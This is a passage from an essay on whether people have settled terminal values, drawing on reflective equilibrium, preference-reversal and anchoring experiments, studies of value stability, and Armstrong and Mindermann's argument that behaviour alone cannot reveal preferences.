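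The students who read about charity seem to have moved the other way, if they moved at all. The article argued that it is wrong to buy luxuries with money that could save a life. Afterwards, these students were slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or realised from it how much they would have to give up. A doctor who gives away a tenth of her income after reading such an argument is therefore not typical, and on another day she might have reacted as the students did.

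The follow-up study *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) can be used to check whether discussion brings opinions closer together, because the students answered the same questions before and after the class. All 730 of them read Rachels's article and discussed it, this time with instructors who mostly ate meat. On average they moved towards Rachels's conclusion, and the share who thought that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. But they disagreed with each other almost as much as before. The standard deviation of their answers, which measures how widely opinions are spread, only fell from 1.66 to 1.61 on a seven-point scale.

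At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% did, but the figure ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, more variation than chance would explain. One instructor reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The variation looks like path dependence, since students who had read the same article acted differently depending on who was in the room. It is weaker evidence that their values differed, because average opinions about meat did not vary detectably from one instructor's students to another's. Many students may have followed the people around them.

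Fifty minutes on a one-sided reading can't show what years of discussion would do. It's also unclear whether the changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment in economics classes, in which students bought less meat at first but had roughly returned to their old habits by the end of the academic year. Anyone who defines a person's values as what she would hold after reflection has to specify how long after.

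### Living with several answers

One response is to hope that better reflection would lead to a single answer. Freivogel points out that people who reach very different conclusions can treat the disagreement as a reason to think again, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who compared their views would agree much sooner. Judges do something like this when they follow precedent. The prospect of agreement is encouraging for a theory of justice, which people have to share, but less helpful for personal values. If the listener gives up Schubert because her friends prefer quartets, her agreement with them is no reason to think she has found out what she valued all along.

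It would be more useful if reflection always led a person to the same answer, and stricter rules could make it do so. For example, if the listener always considered instrumental pieces first, she would get the same answer every time, but only because of a rule unrelated to how much she cares about Schubert.

Gloor accepts that reflection may leave some questions open. Gloor calls a person's values *under-defined* if even complete knowledge of her beliefs and psychology would not identify a unique set of values as hers. Values can be under-defined to different degrees, and this is often harmless. For example, a listener who would happily go to either of two concerts loses nothing by having no settled view about quartets.

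Whether reflection leads to a single answer can matter more when someone relies on it to guide her life. Gloor describes a person who believes that there are objective moral truths and therefore avoids forming convictions wherever sensible people disagree. If she learned that there are probably no such truths, and that reflection might never settle these questions for her, she might wish she had formed convictions earlier. According to Gloor, people have to form some convictions at some point, or their reflection won't reach a conclusion. But there is no obviously right moment to do it, because someone who commits early may miss an argument that would have changed her mind, and waiting may bring her no closer to an answer.

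This is a reasonable way to live, but it means the constitutive reading can't always settle what a person values. On that reading, something is a person's value because she would hold to it after reflection. If she might or might not hold to it, there is no fact about whether she values it. On the evidential reading, there could still be a fact that reflection fails to reveal. Carlsmith's view that people partly create their values fits under-defined values better, since a person who finds several answers open to her can choose one.

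A more cautious account would count something as a person's value only if she would accept it on every good path of reflection. The listener accepts the Bach suite and the modern song in either order, so she values both, while the quartet and the Schubert song remain unsettled. On this account, reflection still determines a person's values, but not necessarily all of them.

However, the shared part may not be a position she could ever reach. No rule of the kind she uses would accept the suite and the modern song but neither of the other pieces. With a limit of one difference, every rule accepts three of the four. The views she would hold in every equilibrium therefore do not form an equilibrium, and someone who defends reflective equilibrium because it makes a person's outlook fit together has to give up some of that advantage.

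Requiring that *every* path agree would also be very demanding, since one eccentric path could remove almost anything from the list. If only *most* paths had to agree, a person could count as holding a combination of values that most paths don't lead to. Suppose three paths are equally good. On the first, a woman values both solitude and fame, on the second only solitude, and on the third only fame. Most paths include solitude and most include fame, so she would count as valuing both, although only the first path leads her to do so. We would also need a way to count paths, and the result could change depending on whether we counted two slightly different orders of reading as one path or two.

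These difficulties matter least where different ways of reflecting clearly lead to the same answer. Almost any sensible way of reflecting would probably leave the doctor with her love of medicine and without much attachment to cigarettes. Her concern for the strangers depends more on the order in which she considers things. If she pictured them before thinking about her own family's needs, she might keep that concern as something she values for its own sake. If she began with her family, she might decide that she had never owed the strangers anything and stop giving.

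## Whether people have settled terminal values at all

A listener who keeps the quartet after reflecting in one order and the Schubert song after reflecting in another may have had no settled taste to discover. Many psychologists who study decisions think this is common, and that people often build a preference when asked for one, from whatever is at hand, such as the wording of the question or a number they have just heard. If people build their terminal values this way too, then all the accounts of what makes something a terminal value describe something that doesn't exist.

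People could still describe each other as having terminal values. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's moves, although no instruction in the program was about moving the queen early. Similarly, "She values justice for its own sake" might sum up how a woman votes, argues and spends her money without referring to anything in her head.

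A person might resolve even conflicts between values without weighing them against each other. An animal could, for example, play when all is well, look for food when its blood sugar is low, run from danger, and freeze when it is both hungry and in danger. It would have a rule for every conflict without ever comparing food with safety on a common scale. An observer could write down a utility function that fits the animal's behaviour, even though the animal doesn't use one.

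### Bets that people choose and price differently

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who published it in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. One bet in each pair was a likely win of a small sum and the other a less likely win of a large one. A typical pair from later experiments was:

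- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1 (worth $3.86 on average)
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50 (worth $3.85 on average)

Participants chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet she chose. But 127 of the 173 participants (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

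In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments they had designed to discredit this work as applied to economics. They suspected, for example, that people were careless because little was at stake. But when participants chose the safer bet, those who received a flat fee still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time, and those who played for real money did so 70% of the time. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, at 10% and 13%, so random mistakes can't explain the pattern.

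Preference reversals are not inevitable. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals, both in markets and outside them. According to Collins and James (2015), Grether and Cox made reversals less common.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about terminal values. The participants presumably all wanted money, and they were inconsistent only about which of two almost equally good bets was the better way to get it. But the results do undermine the natural assumption that choosing and pricing both measure a ranking that a person already has.

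### Prices that start from a random number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003) showed 55 business students some wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. They asked each student whether she would buy each item at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. The students knew they might really have to buy something at these prices. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers.

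The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so the researchers next used something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched sound, and let people hear it first. In one experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78. They said whether they would listen to the sound again for that sum, and then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the others for $3.55.

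The order of the questions mattered too. Students who began with the shortest sound and worked up asked for $7.15 to hear the ten-minute sound, while those who priced the ten-minute sound first asked for $5.16. Yet both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, which is why the researchers called the prices coherent as well as arbitrary. Each student began with a more or less random price and kept later prices in line with it, so someone who saw only one student's answers might mistake the pattern for a settled dislike of noise.

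Experience didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds and considered a suggested payment before pricing each one. Some students got suggestions of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others got them in reverse order. By the third sound everyone had considered all three sums, but those who started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who started with 10.

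A market did not remove the effect of the suggested price either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups given a high suggested price did not converge with those given a low one. The average payment for listening to a sound was 59 cents in the high groups and 8 cents in the low groups. This complicates the encouraging evidence on preference reversals. Ariely and colleagues note that people bidding on gambles in a similar auction adjusted their bids to the market price. People may become more consistent in a market because they copy each other rather than because they discover what they really prefer.

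The same researchers later argued in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. That claim is more relevant to terminal values, because whether an experience is pleasant concerns what someone wants for its own sake.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In 2012, the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of random numbers on prices. A 2014 replication of the unpleasant-sounds experiment found a smaller effect than the original.

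### What stays the same for years

If people made up all their values on the spot, their answers about what matters in life should change a lot from year to year. Psychologists usually study this with Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence (care for people one is close to), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction, security, tradition and power. Respondents rate how important each value is to them, or how much they resemble a person who holds it.

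Researchers then calculate a correlation between people's answers at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties for *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* and found average correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for four broader groups of values, during a period when the pandemic disrupted daily life.

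Over longer periods the figures are lower. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times in 12 years. The average correlation between the first and last surveys was 0.44, but it had already fallen to 0.53 after one year. If people's values had changed that much in a year and kept changing at the same rate, the correlation after 12 years would have been close to zero. Much of the early drop is therefore probably noise, meaning random variation in how people answer the questionnaire. If it was all noise, the underlying correlation over the whole period was about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83.

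Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, and it was lower for the youngest generation (0.48) than for baby-boomers (0.64). This is weaker evidence of stable personal values than it seems, because most people rank these values in a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest, among representative samples from 13 nations, teachers in 56 and students in 54. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the shared order. So one person's ranking in 2008 would probably also resemble a stranger's in 2020.

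The values people care about most seem to be the most stable. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found an average correlation of 0.55 between the two sets of scores. For valuing wealth and the power it brings, the correlation was 0.92 among people who rated it relatively high and 0.25 among those who rated it relatively low. Most values followed this pattern, but benevolence and security did not.

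Even steady values can change over a lifetime. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German surveys that covered 18 and 26 years, and found that all the values it studied kept changing until about age 40. As people got older, they generally cared more about others and about security and tradition, and less about success and power.

These studies could be measuring a stable self-image rather than stable values. Someone who thinks of herself as kind might keep saying she values kindness, whatever she really cares about. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's reports of someone's values were no less stable over three years than her own. This is some evidence against the objection, although friends can also hold on to an outdated impression.

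A bigger problem is that the questionnaires don't separate ends from means. A woman may rate security highly every year because she needs it to bring up her children. Her answers would then be stable, but she would value her children's welfare, not security, for its own sake.

### How prices can wobble while priorities hold

The two sets of findings are compatible, because pricing things is much harder than ranking them. A walker may see at a glance that one hill is higher than another without knowing how many metres high either is. If someone suggests a figure, she may well start from it. Similarly, more than 95% of Ariely's students valued the cordless keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their social security numbers. In the experiment with 90 students, the random number changed the price they put on the sound but not where they ranked it in a list of annoyances that included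 missing a bus and finding that the milk was off.

The gap between the options also matters. Most people rank benevolence well above power, so a small influence on the day they are asked won't reverse the order. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately used bets that were almost equally good, where a small influence can decide the choice.

The doctor gives a tenth, which is a traditional figure. If the argument she read had suggested 3%, she might have given 3% and felt just as sure that it was right. The amount is therefore poor evidence of how much she cares about the strangers. But she might reliably rank a stranger's recovery above a better car, whatever figure she had in mind when asked.

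So the evidence that people construct their preferences casts more doubt on whether a person has settled trade-offs between her values than on whether she has those values. This is still a problem for any theory that gives her a utility function. To say what she should do when her family's comfort conflicts with the strangers' health, the function has to specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. If she has never settled this, there may be no number for an observer to find.

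### One choice and four explanations

Even if a person has a complete and settled set of values, her behaviour alone can't reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who knows what someone would do in every possible situation. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer.

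They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. A planner p turns these scores into behaviour, and includes all her biases and weaknesses as well as her reasoning. If π is her behaviour, then:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R, which is like having to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten. For any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

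Suppose the doctor can spend her break smoking or going for a walk, and she smokes. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for smoking | Score for walking | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes smoking | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| She is perverse and hates smoking | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| She values neither | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the scores |
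| She prefers walking but has a craving | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score unless a craving overrides it |

Watching her for longer doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. If she goes for a walk whenever a friend is free, walking with a friend can score 2 under the first explanation and −2 under the second. In general, if we reverse every score and also reverse how the planner responds to scores, the behaviour stays the same.

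Faced with this kind of problem, scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, the perverse doctor is about as simple as the rational one, because the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The doctor who values nothing is simpler still, or very nearly so, because any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else.

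The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. For example, it would have to include how far a random number can shift what she would pay for chocolate, and why the shift is different for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this extra complexity but present it as a conjecture. If they are right, a preference for simplicity leads away from the reasonable explanation.

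A score that someone always tries to lower is just a penalty, so we could define the perverse doctor's value as whatever she steers towards. That convention rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between the first and the fourth, which is the choice that matters to her.

To make that choice, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that people usually choose well when a decision is easy and they are calm. If the doctor walks on quiet days and smokes after bad shifts, that assumption favours the fourth explanation. Another might be that regret is a sign of a mistake. An economist who assumes instead that people's choices reveal their preferences will conclude that the doctor values smoking.

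We can't settle what a smoker values just by asking her, because her answer is also behaviour. She might be content to smoke and say she wants to quit because she likes to sound responsible. To treat her answer as evidence, we have to assume that what she says sincerely is a good guide to what she values, and choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that.

People make assumptions like these all the time, and often agree on when a friend is acting against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. This agreement is useful in practice but doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

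Their result is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it doesn't show that people lack values either. The four explanations describe different processes inside the doctor. A brain scan might distinguish some of them, but it would not settle whether her craving counts as one of her values.

### The rational agent inside the shell

Economists have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which is awkward if those preferences depend on irrelevant details. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this *preference purification*.

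Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach relies on an implausible picture of the mind. The approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed.

A cafeteria customer might take the cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if that is at the front. He may not be making an error, since he may know how both taste and how they will affect his weight, and just fancy whatever he sees first. An economist who wants to know which he really prefers might ask what he would choose if he made no errors, but even with perfect logic and a perfect memory, he could still fancy whatever he saw first. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, points out that this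 error-free inner agent would need some way of reasoning that produces the same preferences in every context, and argues that nobody has shown that there is one.

This objection from economists resembles the earlier one that nobody can say which conditions are ideal, but it goes further. The earlier objection allowed that a person might have many possible idealised selves. According to the economists' version, removing her biases may leave her with no preference at all on some questions, because the biases helped produce the preferences she had.

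One reply is that purifying people's preferences, or correcting them for mistakes, is sometimes harmless. If a shopper misreads a label, we can correct her without assuming that she has a separate rational self inside her. But her mistake, like that of the widower who paid to support an orphan who didn't exist, is only about means, so it doesn't show that we can correct terminal values in the same way.

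Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a more general reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification doesn't require an inner agent if we understand it in terms of structural rationality. On this approach, the customer's purified preferences would be a consistent version of the ones he has, not a set that already existed inside him.

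That answers the charge that purification assumes a strange psychology, but it doesn't always settle what the person prefers. The cafeteria customer could become consistent by always taking the cake or always taking the fruit. If he also wants to lose weight, that would favour the fruit. If nothing else he cares about is relevant to the choice, his preference is probably under-defined in Gloor's harmless sense.

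### Facts that introspection doesn't reach

Someone can accept most of this evidence and still think there are facts about what people care about that they can't yet discover by introspection. On this view, nothing matters independently of anyone's attitudes, but a person can be mistaken about her own values because her conscious mind is only part of her brain and has limited access to the rest. For example, she can sincerely but wrongly claim to value only the total amount of happiness in the world.

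We have two reasons to expect mistakes of this kind. Evolution and each person's history shaped human motives through a long series of accidents, so a short description of them is unlikely to be accurate. People's aims also often change as they pursue them. Someone trying to make a relationship happy may discover that she wants to leave it, and someone who wants to serve God may stop believing but still want other people to flourish.

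The view explains why the students' prices were so easy to shift. If a person can't observe how much she dislikes a noise, she has to guess, and she can start from a number she has just heard. The view also fits the stability of broad priorities, which she can learn about from years of her own reactions. She can act on her values without a complete account of them, because she can still know that she prefers joy to misery and her friends' company to their absence.

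However, those who think people construct their preferences can explain the same results by saying there was nothing to observe. To separate the two views, we would need cases in which a person's guess about her values turns out wrong by some standard other than her next guess. The man who loses his faith may be such a case. If he had cared about others only because God told him to, his concern should have faded with his belief, but it didn't. That is evidence that he had misdescribed his motives all along, although he could also have formed a new attachment while he still believed.
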